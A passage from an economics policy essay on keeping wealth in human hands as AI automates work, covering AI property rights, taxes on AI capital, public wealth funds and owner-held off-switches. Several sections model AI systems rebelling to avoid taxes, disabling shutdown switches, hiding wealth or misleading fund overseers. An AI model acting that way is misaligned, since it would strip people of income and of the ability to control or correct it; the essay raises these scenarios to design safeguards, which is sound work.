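A ban on self-supporting AI would keep income and assets in human hands, but it would leave AI systems with little to lose, a situation that Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, considers dangerous. The ban would also have to work in every country with enough computing power, because AI systems that could support themselves in one country could trade with the rest of the world.

A larger reserve of property is worth more to people, but it is also a better target. By the earlier calculation, if people hold 30% of wealth in protected land, robbing them is worthwhile at any added risk below 30%, compared with 5% if they hold 5%. The Cherokees had a reserve whose borders the United States had recognised in treaties, but it lasted only as long as the United States, the stronger side, chose to respect it. A reserve would be safest while people still command the police and army.

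### Registering AI owners and making them pay

If AI systems can own property, courts need to know whose property it is. A system may run as a million copies, and Salib and Goldstein don't settle how to count them. A register could tie each group of copies to one legal entity with its own accounts, much like the "A-corp" in *How to Count AIs*. Anyone defrauded by an AI agent would then know whom to sue and which assets a court could seize.

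Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property only if they fulfilled certain duties. Systems might have to report how they use their computing power, give regulators copies of their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and avoid buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped a system gain power, because the violation may not have harmed anyone yet.

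Fines deter only owners with enough to lose. Suppose an AI system can gain 100 by breaking a rule and regulators catch one violation in ten. The fine has to be more than 1,000 to make the violation unprofitable on average. If the system owns only 200, no fine can deter it. The law could require a deposit or insurance before an AI system may trade, or make the developer pay any part of a fine that the system cannot.

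There is a good argument for keeping developers liable in any case. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI agent to writing a contract that cannot cover every situation. Developers reward the behaviour they want, but they can't be sure what goal the agent has learned. Hadfield and Koh also note that an agent might deliberately change its preferences, so a penalty that deters it now may not deter it later. A developer that shares the liability has a reason to keep watching the agent, but it needs the power to correct or stop it. That power weakens the independence that property rights were supposed to give the agent.

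### What happens if the choice is wrong

| Choice | What it depends on | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems remain property | Developers can control them, and courts can spot people who act as fronts | Systems with nothing to lose may hide their wealth or attack |
| AI systems may own anything | They continue to need each other and a law that also protects people | People face stronger opponents after giving up much of the income they could have used to defend themselves |
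| AI systems may own some things, with land and energy reserved for people | Governments can enforce the reserve against owners far richer than themselves | People lose the reserve through loopholes or force, and may have nothing else |

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late. They argue that weak systems could do little harm with rights, and that people would quickly unite to take the rights away if an AI system did something frightening. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case. AI systems will rely on their rights only if people cannot easily withdraw them, and that makes a mistake hard to correct. Withdrawing the rights would also mean confiscating property, which by Assadi's reasoning could alarm every AI system that had obeyed the law.

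A ban is easier to reverse than a grant of property rights, because a legislature can lift it without taking anything from anyone. That favours keeping the ban while AI systems own nothing and are weak enough to control. The argument no longer holds once they are strong enough to resist, because granting rights then might look like a concession to force and do little to build trust. Legislators would have to lift the ban before that point, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it will probably be hard to tell when it is near.

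## Choosing a tax that reaches output people never consume

A government that can still enforce its laws can take a share of what machines produce and pass it on to people, whoever owns the machines. Existing taxes would do this badly. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Amazon's effective rate is 1.4% and Microsoft's is 2.4%, compared with an official rate of 21%.

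Korinek and Lockwood ask what should replace these taxes and divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of the output. In the second, AI systems also use most of the output.

### While people still consume most of the output

A tax on wages cannot raise more than the wages themselves, and those become a smaller fraction of output as machines take over. High rates also lead people to work less. Korinek and Lockwood combine the two effects in a formula for the most that a wage tax can raise, as a fraction of output:

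(1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much people cut their work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, but only 9.5% when it is 90% and 1% when it is 99%. Output may grow enough to make up for the smaller share. If it rises tenfold while capital's share goes from 40% to 90%, the most the tax can raise roughly doubles in absolute terms. A wage tax could then still pay for today's public services, but it couldn't give people a steady share of a growing economy.

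A consumption tax also reaches capital income if the owners spend it. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. For example, a 25% tax on purchases works like a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, because under either one, someone with 100 can buy goods worth 80. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because someone who waits a year and earns 5% can buy goods worth 84, which is still 5% more. A tax on the return would reduce the reward for waiting, and people would build fewer machines. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax the normal return in the first stage only if evasion or administrative costs kept consumption taxes too low.

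Governments in the United States collect about a quarter of output in tax. To raise all of that from consumption, they would need a rate of about 37.5%. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), the Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl doubts that this change would be much of a shock, because most rich countries already tax consumption and the American income tax exempts many kinds of saving. He worries more about people who lose their careers, and suggests using some of the revenue to subsidise work that they find meaningful.

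### When a consumption tax misses most of the output

If an economy produces 1,000 units and people consume 100, a 37.5% consumption tax raises less than 4% of output. The other 900 units could belong to a few owners who already have all they want, or to AI systems with purposes of their own. If AI systems own everything, the tax is useless, because people can spend only what the state gives them. To reach the output people don't consume, the state has to tax capital itself, including the normal return.

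Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut each year while the rest of the forest keeps growing. In their model, a single AI entity owns all capital, *K*, and production needs no human work. Output is *A* × *K*, so doubling the capital doubles the output. Output includes the capital left after a year of use.

Suppose the entity starts with 100 units of capital and *A* is 1.25. Each year has four steps:

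1. The 100 units become 125, of which 25 are new output after replacing what wore out.
2. The AI entity spends some of this, say 5 units, on ends of its own. This spending does nothing for people, and the state cannot tax it.
3. The state takes a fraction τ of the remaining 120, and people consume it.
4. Whatever is left becomes next year's capital.

The entity has to decide what fraction of output, *s*, to spend on itself. Korinek and Lockwood assume that it values every 1% increase in its spending equally, however much it already spends, and that it values next year's spending γ times as much as this year's. Its capital next year will be

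(1 − τ) × (1 − *s*) × *A* × *K*.

The tax reduces this by the same percentage whatever *s* is. Since the entity cares only about percentage changes, the tax gives it no reason to save more or less.

To find the best *s*, consider a small increase, Δ. This year's spending rises by the proportion Δ/*s*. Next year's capital falls by the proportion Δ/(1 − *s*), and so does spending in every later year. Those later years have a combined weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). At the best *s*, the gain equals the loss:

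1/*s* = [γ/(1 − γ)] × [1/(1 − *s*)], so *s* = 1 − γ.

Neither the tax rate nor *A* affects the share of output the entity spends on itself. If γ is 0.96, that share is 4%, or 5 units out of 125.

The state faces the same kind of choice on people's behalf. People consume τ × γ × *A* × *K* this year, and capital is multiplied by (1 − τ) × γ × *A*. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. If people also value each 1% increase equally, and value next year's consumption β times as much as this year's, the same calculation gives

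τ = 1 − β.

With β = 0.96, the best rate is 4%. The AI entity's patience and productivity affect how much people receive, but not the rate.

The 4% rate applies to all 120 units, including the capital from the year before. It takes 4.8 units, almost a quarter of the 20 by which capital would otherwise have grown. The tax is therefore closer to an annual wealth tax than to a tax on profits.

The best rate is higher if people dislike large differences in consumption between years. If capital grows quickly, people will be much richer later, so they would rather take more now. Korinek and Lockwood measure willingness to shift consumption between years by σ, which is 1 in the basic case. The general formula is

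τ = 1 − β^σ × (γ*A*)^(σ−1).

With σ = 0.5 and γ*A* = 1.2, the rate is about 11%. The table shows the example under both rates and two higher ones.

| Tax rate | Annual growth of capital | People's consumption in the first year | Ten years later | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15.2% | 4.8 | 20 | 81 |
| 10.6% (the "11%" case) | 7.3% | 12.7 | 26 | 52 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
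| 25% | −10% | 30 | 10 | 4 |

People consume more under the 11% tax for the first 14 years, and more under the 4% tax after that. Any rate above 16.7% shrinks the capital being taxed. Under the 4% tax, people consume 4.8 of the 25 units of new output, or 19%, and this share stays the same every year. Under the 11% tax, their share is 51%. A steady tax can therefore stop the human share from falling towards zero, even if AI systems own all the capital.

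The formula doesn't guarantee that people have enough to live on. If they need 10 units in the first year, a 4% tax gives them less than half of that. The state would have to charge at least 8.3% at first and could lower the rate as capital grew. The value of β is also a moral choice. A society that cared about its distant descendants almost as much as about itself would set β close to 1 and take almost nothing now.

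The model also has only one good, so it leaves out the risk that rising land and energy prices could reduce the number of people the same revenue can feed.

### Taxing rents separately

Because a tax on rent doesn't discourage investment, Korinek and Lockwood would allow rates close to 100% on rents the state can identify, on top of the tax on ordinary capital. Besides land, they mention radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate. In Korinek's earlier model, where people and machines compete for a fixed factor, a tax that took five-ninths of the factor's rent would support as many people as if people owned five-ninths of the factor.

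Profits from risky projects can look like rent. Suppose ten firms each invest 10 in an AI project that has a one-in-ten chance of returning 110. The winner makes a profit of 100, but the average return is only 10%, which may be just enough to persuade firms to invest. If the state takes half of the winner's profit, each firm can expect only 6 back for the 10 it puts in, and none will invest.

The state can avoid this by sharing the losses too. If it pays half of every firm's investment and takes half of the proceeds, each firm puts in 5 for a one-in-ten chance of 55, and its expected return is still 10%. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax that works this way in theory, but note that governments find it hard to treat gains and losses alike.

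### Compute, robots, tokens or services

Most proposals for taxing AI target something more visible than capital or consumption. Korinek and Lockwood sort these proposals by what they tax, which largely determines when each would be useful.

| Tax | What it falls on | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (chips and data centres) | Capital | A backup, because it discourages investment | Useful, because it reaches the main asset of AI systems |
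| Robots | Capital | A backup, for the same reason | Useful for robots that AI systems own |
| Tokens sold to final users | Human consumption | Suitable, with an exemption for business use | Misses what AI systems use themselves |
| Final AI services, such as robot cleaning | Human consumption | Suitable, through existing sales taxes | Misses what AI systems use themselves |

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht compares a compute tax to taxing ladders to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands. He would make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts. That is good advice while people eat the coconuts, but a tax on eating them raises nothing if the owners plant them all to grow more trees.

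There is also a case for taxing robots early, while human work still pays. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz on how such a tax could steer firms towards technology that makes workers more productive. The tax would stop having this effect once labour had lost most of its value.

*Position*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, is the most detailed proposal for a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies bill by the token. Under a 10% tax, a company that charges a user $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the user lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too. The tax would apply only to final use, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

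Companies could cheat by underreporting tokens or hiding the ones a model uses to reason before it answers. *Position* proposes that cloud providers keep an independent count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. *Position* acknowledges that only these inspections would work at present. The cloud provider's count also wouldn't be independent if the provider and the AI company were the same firm.

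Irwin, Wu and Barez limit their proposal to the first stage because they consider the second an extreme forecast. Their exemption for businesses is sensible in the first stage, since taxing every step of production would raise costs repeatedly. But in the second stage it would exempt nearly all the output the tax needs to reach, because automated mines, chip plants and power companies could buy AI services from each other without owing the tax.

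The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill that went to committee in the US House of Representatives in August, would reach somewhat further. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise with unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That revenue would include some transactions with affiliated companies.

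According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, a company that runs a freely available model itself would owe the tax when it uses the model to cut workforce costs. This test works for a bank that replaces its clerks, but a company that never had employees might escape the tax.

Korinek and Lockwood think the corporate income tax could be a starting point for the second stage, since it already applies to legal entities that are not people. But it would need a major change, because companies can now deduct the cost of their equipment and the interest on their debts, which largely exempts the normal return. Suppose an automated company earns 100, spends it all on new servers and can deduct the full cost at once. If it does this every year, it can grow indefinitely without paying tax. A harvesting tax would have to apply to the money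 spent on servers.

### Capital that moves and output that nobody sells

The harvesting model has one economy and one tax, so capital cannot move to avoid the tax. In practice, a company could build its next data centre in a country with lower taxes. Even if none of the existing capital moved, untaxed capital abroad would grow faster than taxed capital at home. In the earlier example, an untaxed rival that started at the same size would be 2.3 times as large as the taxed capital after twenty years if the home country charged 4%, and 9.3 times as large if it charged 11%.

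A token tax handles relocation better because it depends on where the user is, not where the servers are. Other countries can still resist it. *Position* notes that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and suggests that groups of countries act together. In the second stage, however, a country may have few users to tax, because AI systems abroad can trade with each other without any customers in that country. Taxes on land, power stations and mineral deposits would be more dependable, since owners cannot move these assets.

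Some output would be hard to tax even within one country because nobody sells it. A company that mines its own metal, makes its own chips and generates its own electricity has few sales for the state to tax. Its AI managers may exchange billions of tokens a day without selling any. A tax on capital doesn't depend on sales, but the state has to value the capital, and an AI model that has never been on the market has no obvious price. A company can also sell a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country for less than it is worth and then pay high fees to use it, which moves profit to that country.

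Physical inputs are harder to hide. Governments could meter a data centre's electricity or keep a register of advanced chips, which *Position* recommends for companies that run their own models. *Position* objects to taxing computing operations directly because a company that halves the operations needed for a task also halves its tax, even though the task still displaces as much human work. This is a serious drawback for a tax meant to replace lost wage taxes, but it matters less in the second stage, where the main concern is how much energy and land machines take from people, which a tax on electricity addresses directly.

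### Why AI systems would pay

In the harvesting model, the state can see all the capital, knows what it is worth and always collects what it is owed. The AI entity decides only how much to spend on itself. It doesn't hide assets, lobby for a lower rate or refuse to pay.

Weinzierl accepts these assumptions if people are still in charge of the AI systems. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits regardless of what economic theory recommends, and he thinks they do so partly because these taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate. A tax that slowed growth a little would hardly matter in a very rich economy. But he asks why the AI systems would "allow" anyone to tax their owners if people were not in charge, and he suspects that taxation would then no longer mean much.

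This is a strong objection, because even a 4% tax gives a patient AI entity a good reason to rebel. Suppose the entity was certain to win a fight that would destroy a fifth of its capital. In the example, it would make up the loss in less than six years by no longer paying the tax, or in about two years if the tax were 11%. These figures overstate the danger if the entity might lose, or if there are many AI owners who each want the others to keep paying. Korinek and Lockwood's model has only one AI entity, and their paper doesn't explain why it would comply.

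In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) expected fully automated companies to pay corporate taxes, which the state would hand out as pensions. The state would gradually lower the retirement age towards birth until nearly everyone lived on a pension. Robots would have no vote, so people would set the taxes. The companies would pay because their builders had built obedience to the law into them, and "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any that broke it.

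In Moravec's plan, companies pay taxes that fund people's pensions, then compete for the pensioners' money. This belongs to the first stage, because his companies still need human customers. If an automated economy could grow by trading with itself, its companies would no longer need those customers, and the plan would depend entirely on the built-in laws. Like Assadi's idea of training AI systems to hand over their wages, it would work only if people could make the systems obey reliably, in this case through every later redesign.

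He also describes how the plan could fail. Communities that tax too heavily drive companies away, so they learn to expect less. Some companies move their research into space, where energy and room are plentiful. If the parent company on Earth goes bankrupt, its space division keeps operating alone, far from voters and tax collectors. It redesigns itself repeatedly, and its built-in laws gradually matter less.

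## Choosing a form of ownership people could keep

A tax takes part of what machines produce but leaves the machines with their owners, so people have nothing to fall back on if the owners stop paying. The alternative is to give people a claim on the machines themselves. Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control over capital they give people. Gifts from owners give none. A basic income, a sovereign wealth fund and universal basic capital give progressively more, and universal basic capital gives the most when people also have a device that lets them switch off the equipment they own.

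### Promises to share

The weakest arrangement is the custom of giving among robot owners, which nobody outside the group can enforce. If donations started to shrink as a fraction of the owners' wealth, the custom would be failing, but the recipients could do nothing about it.

A windfall clause is a contract that an AI company signs before it is rich, binding it to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues worked out the idea in 2020, measuring a windfall against world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company promises a fifth of any profit above 1% of world output. If its profit reached 2%, it would owe $240 billion, or about $30 for each person on Earth.

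The company might never owe anything, because it could keep its reported profit low by spending its income on growth, just as it could to avoid corporate income tax. It could also renegotiate the terms. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may be worth more or less than the original promise, but the terms changed before there was any windfall to share.

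A basic income is an equal cash payment from the state to everyone. It improves on a windfall clause because the state can tax every company, including those that promised nothing. But people still have no claim on the machines and depend on the government's willingness to keep paying. Trammell and Ho add that the state might restrict borrowing against future payments, as American law does with Social Security, so people can't spend their income years in advance.

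The state could also provide food, housing and other necessities directly. If rents tripled, the state rather than tenants would have to find the extra money. But cuts would be harder to spot, because they would show up as waiting lists and damp flats while the official entitlement stayed the same.

### Why a state might give capital instead of cash

People who receive cash can buy shares with it, so giving them capital instead needs a justification. One of the three that Trammell and Ho offer is that many people might save too little or invest badly, because they are used to always being able to work or rely on the state.

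Who owns capital also affects people other than the owners. A woman who sells her shares to a billionaire gets a fair price, but her neighbours may suffer if he becomes powerful enough to dominate them. Trammell and Ho worry about this particularly in a world of self-replicating drones. They compare the case for widespread capital ownership to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects gun owners' neighbours from oppression too.

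The remaining reason is that large funds can buy into private companies that shut out small investors, and can invest at lower cost. If capital earns 5% a year, a small investor who pays 1% of her investment in annual fees loses a fifth of her return, while a fund with costs of 0.05% loses a hundredth. A fund can also cast all its votes together, whereas a million small shareholders would have to organise first.

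Cost favours one very large fund, but such a fund would raise the same concern about concentrated ownership. If the government behind the fund stopped holding elections, a handful of officials would control more capital than any billionaire.

### Public funds

A state that owns shares through a sovereign wealth fund receives dividends and can vote as a shareholder. Trammell and Ho point out that it keeps both rights wherever a company moves, so relocation is less of a problem than for a tax. A country without AI companies of its own could buy shares in foreign ones. Norway's fund already invests only abroad.

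Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion by late 2025, helps pay for public services instead of sending people cheques. Since 2001 the main parties have agreed to limit what governments take from it, over time, to its expected return. They set this at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. At the current size of the fund, 3% is more than $10,000 a person a year. Voters could abandon the rule at any election, but most parties have continued to support it.

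Alaska has protected the capital in its oil fund better than the dividend the fund pays residents. Alaskans voted in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and they have received a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half anyway, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but the dividend competes with schools and roads for money in every budget. In 2025 the fund was worth more than $80 billion, but the dividend was $1,000, although the formula in state law would have given more than $3,000.

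OpenAI and others have proposed similar funds for AI. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would hold shares in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the proposal does not specify where the fund's money would come from, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In Britain, Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund.

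By July OpenAI was discussing a more specific offer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, with other AI companies contributing similar stakes. This would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at about $42.6 billion. Paying out 5% of that value each year would give each American about $6.50 a year.

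In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger proposal, a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. The resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that harm the public. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that the tax would apply to companies with AI sales above $200 million a year, and that the fund could not sell its shares or bail out AI companies. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

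AI companies are a harder case than oil. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that they differ greatly from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. One obvious difference is that oil can't move and governments could charge for extracting it, whereas AI companies can move and already have shareholders.

A state that owns AI companies also has a reason to regulate them lightly. If safety rules delayed a new model and lowered share prices by 10%, a 5% stake in OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, but Sanders' fund would lose $700 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that companies may want a government stake as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. According to 鲍, in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, David Sacks, formerly the White House's head of AI policy, warned that direct ownership could also help the government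 build a system of mass surveillance. Ownership might be weakening regulation if regulators repeatedly made exceptions for the fund's companies, and the government might be abusing its stake if those companies gave it data or services that no private shareholder could demand.

### What stake would pay everyone

If half of the companies in Sanders' bill is worth $7 trillion, a 5% payout on that half would give each of 330 million people about $1,060 a year. If the public owned every share, each person would receive about $2,100. Paying everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund of $132 trillion, and all of these companies together are worth about $14 trillion.

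Suppose their value then rises twentyfold, to $280 trillion. A 47% stake would then pay everyone $20,000 a year. Buying this stake at today's prices would cost a government $6.6 trillion, as much as one year of the payments, while buying it after the rise would cost $132 trillion. The US government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, taken in August 2025, is a small real example of buying early. Axios reports that the shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, when the same stake would have cost almost five times as much.

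Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so the government would not get a bargain just by buying early, and it could lose most of what it paid if AI disappoints. The better argument for buying AI shares is that they would work as insurance. They would probably be worth most if machines took over most work, which is when people would need the income.

The timing of transfers also matters if companies pay a tax in shares. The table assumes that companies worth $14 trillion today pay dividends of 5% a year and still grow by 15% a year. The last column assumes that half of the total value after twenty years is in companies that do not exist yet.

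| Public stake | Yearly payment per person at first | Twenty years later | Same, if new companies make up half the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, once | $106 | $1,700 | $870 |
| 2.5% every year | $53 | $14,300 | At least $7,200 |
| 50%, once | $1,060 | $17,400 | $8,700 |

The yearly transfer starts with the smallest payment but gives the public 41% of the older companies after twenty years. It would also apply to new companies, which guards against the dilution that comes from owning only older assets. But investors would expect further transfers and might invest less, as with any capital tax.

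The payments in the table depend on dividends that many AI companies cannot pay. Sanders told reporters that his fund's payments would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many of the companies make no profit. To give the fund $350 billion a year, they would also have to pay their other shareholders $350 billion a year. A fund that sold 5% of its shares each year could pay people immediately, but its stake would halve in about 14 years.

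### Shares in people's own names

Universal basic capital gives every citizen income-producing assets of her own. Dividends go straight to her account, so a governor can't halve them to balance a budget. Each owner would notice if a government took back her shares, and it would have to take them from hundreds of millions of people.

The US already has a small version. It puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds of American shares. At 7% growth, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 by age 18, enough to pay $170 a year at 5%. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes opening these accounts to more people and letting the accounts hold more kinds of assets. It reserves larger measures for a time when unemployment is much higher. Gizmodo lists basic income and AI sovereign wealth funds among the options Anthropic is studying for that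 case.

Anthropic's version would include workers whose jobs are exposed to AI and let them withdraw money while changing careers, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. Allowing withdrawals makes sense if there is another career to move to. If there isn't, a 45-year-old who will never earn wages again might empty her account in the first few years.

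Russia shows how quickly people can lose shares they are free to sell. In 1992 it began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was very high, many people needed cash, and large numbers sold their vouchers for very little. Managers and a few investors gained control of many companies cheaply. A government could watch for this by counting how many citizens still hold their shares and how many votes the largest owners control.

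A ban on selling shares would prevent the simplest version of this, though it would have to close the same kinds of loopholes as a ban on selling land. It could also leave people holding shares in declining companies while new companies took over the economy. Citizens could instead hold units in a fund that keeps buying new companies, but they would depend on the fund's manager. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund that votes its shares aggressively might give citizens more control than scattered private holdings would.

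### Switches that owners hold

At the far end of Trammell and Ho's ranking, each citizen owns physical equipment fitted with a device that lets her direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho mean this partly as an illustration and warn that a badly designed system would carry immense risks. The attraction is that it could replace the strike, because owners could stop production without the agreement of a court or a manager, even after their work had lost its value.

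The number of people needed to trigger a shutdown is hard to choose. Suppose a million people own a data centre and any one of them can turn it off. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so through error or malice, the data centre has only a 37% chance of running all year. If half the owners have to agree, accidents become very unlikely, but 500,000 people have to organise before they can credibly threaten a shutdown.

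What the switches control also matters. People would hesitate to cut power to their own hospitals, and whoever ran the machines would know it. Switches on chip factories or on the construction of new data centres would make a better threat, because stopping growth for a month would do people little harm. But an AI system with goals of its own would have a strong reason to disable the switches before anyone used them.

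Owners could test whether the switches still worked, for example by shutting down a randomly chosen 1% of equipment every year and measuring how much output fell. If it didn't fall, the managers would have built enough spare capacity to ignore the switches.

### A simulation of the policies

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares several policies in a computer model with 2,000 households and 600 periods. Machines' share of tasks rises from 50% to about 95%. Some households persistently earn higher returns than others, which concentrates wealth. Every payment in the model goes to someone else in it, so money cannot appear from nowhere. Wossnig changes one policy at a time and averages the results of 10 to 12 runs.

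Without any government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while a wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15. Most of that reduction comes from the first percentage point of the wealth tax, and rates above 2% don't lower the coefficient any further.

Households pay part of the wealth tax in shares, and the state gradually comes to own most of the capital. The low Gini coefficient therefore describes only what households still own, and people would be secure only if they controlled the state. Wossnig regards the size of the effect as an upper limit, because the model lets the state take shares without affecting their price.

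Public ownership didn't guarantee that the state could pay its bills. Two schemes, state ownership and a citizens' fund, combined a basic income with an income tax of only 15%, and both ended with enormous debts. Wossnig concludes that solvency depends on whether taxes cover what the state has promised, whoever owns the capital.

In other runs, a foreign AI company charges far more than its costs and takes about 13% of the country's output as licence fees. It spends these fees on local shares and ends up with about 70% of the country's capital. Its share falls to 64% with a 15% tax on robot income, to 51% with a 10% levy on AI revenue, and to 40% with a 30% tax on the licence fees that is paid out to residents. In an earlier experiment, foreigners started with 60% of the capital but collected no licence fees. Local savers and the state bought nearly all of it back, even without a tax on the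 foreign owners.

An AI system that kept its own earnings would be in a similar position to the foreign company. The comparison suggests that people could keep their capital if an outside owner earned only ordinary returns, but would struggle to do so if that owner collected a large rent every year and reinvested it. The model exaggerates the danger from foreigners because it assumes they can spend their income only on local assets. That assumption is more realistic for an AI system that aims to expand.

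### When the managers are AI systems

Under every scheme, people could lose effective control to AI managers while keeping their legal rights, but they would have different ways to respond.

| Scheme | What AI managers could do unnoticed | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts and windfall clauses | Keep reported profits below the threshold | Very little, unless a court orders an independent audit |
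| Basic income | Understate the income or capital that the state taxes | Elect a government that taxes electricity and land, which are easier to measure |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Show the fund's officials only what will make them agree | Dismiss the managers, if the fund has replacements |
| Universal basic capital | Always have a plausible reason to keep the profits | Sell their shares if the rules allow it, or organise millions of votes |
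| Capital with off-switches | Build spare equipment without switches | Stop the rest without having to win an argument |

A large public fund has an advantage over individuals here because it can afford auditors and a second set of AI managers from another developer. But the AI managers would have to mislead only a few officials. Sanders' commission would have seven members to follow the decisions of the entire AI industry.

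Owners would not need to understand a company as well if they set rules about its results. A company might have to pay out a fixed percentage of its capital each year, even if its managers said they had better uses for the money. Trammell and Ho also mention ownership structures in which minority shareholders could veto certain changes in company policy. They could then refuse such a change if nobody could explain it to them. Both rules would slow a company's growth somewhat, and its rivals might not adopt them.

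Regular payments can be misleading too. Bernard Madoff paid his clients for years with money from other clients, and the fraud collapsed in 2008 when too many of them asked for their savings at once. A public fund could test its holdings by selling a random part of them every year and using the money to buy homes, farmland or power stations that people can inspect. If the part sold for far less than its value in the accounts, or if the managers kept postponing the sale, the owners would learn of the problem while they still had some chance of replacing the managers.

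## Measuring whether output is already shifting away from people

Owners and voters can act in time only if they notice that people are losing their share of output. National accounts record who buys something but not whether it will ever serve a person, so they don't measure that share. Seven other measures each capture part of it. The figures are for the United States, which has most of the world's advanced AI computing power.

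| Measure | Formula | Latest figure | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | pay and benefits / output | 52.7% | Higher profit margins, work moving abroad |
| Household consumption | household spending / output | 67.6% | War, rationing, easier credit |
| AI investment | spending on AI data centres, chips and networks / output | about 0.8% | A building boom for human customers |
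| Relative prices | price change of what people buy / price change of what machines use | People's goods up 2.1% a year, no official index for machines | Fuel costs, tariffs, old power stations closing |
| Self-replication | capital income along a product's whole supply chain / price of the product | about 50% for semiconductors | Higher profits without any automation |
| Concentration | largest holder's share of AI computing power | US about 75% of the world total | Export controls, an early start |
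| Purchases without a person | value of purchases that no person approved / all purchases | None available | Automatic restocking, computerised share trading |

### Income and consumption

The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, was 52.7% for US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) instead measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is below half. The 49.6% figure is lower than the 52.7% partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work.

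The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price, so it can fall without anyone losing a job. In the year to the third quarter, labour costs per unit rose 1.8%, but prices must have risen faster, since the share fell. Hours worked rose 0.2% and hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, so workers as a group were slightly better off. Owners gained much more, with profits per unit at non-financial corporations rising 18.7%.

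Corporate profits had already risen 22.8% in the year to the second quarter, according to Batten (2026), *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*. AI may be responsible for some of this, but the labour share began a long decline around 2000, two decades before companies could replace workers with language models.

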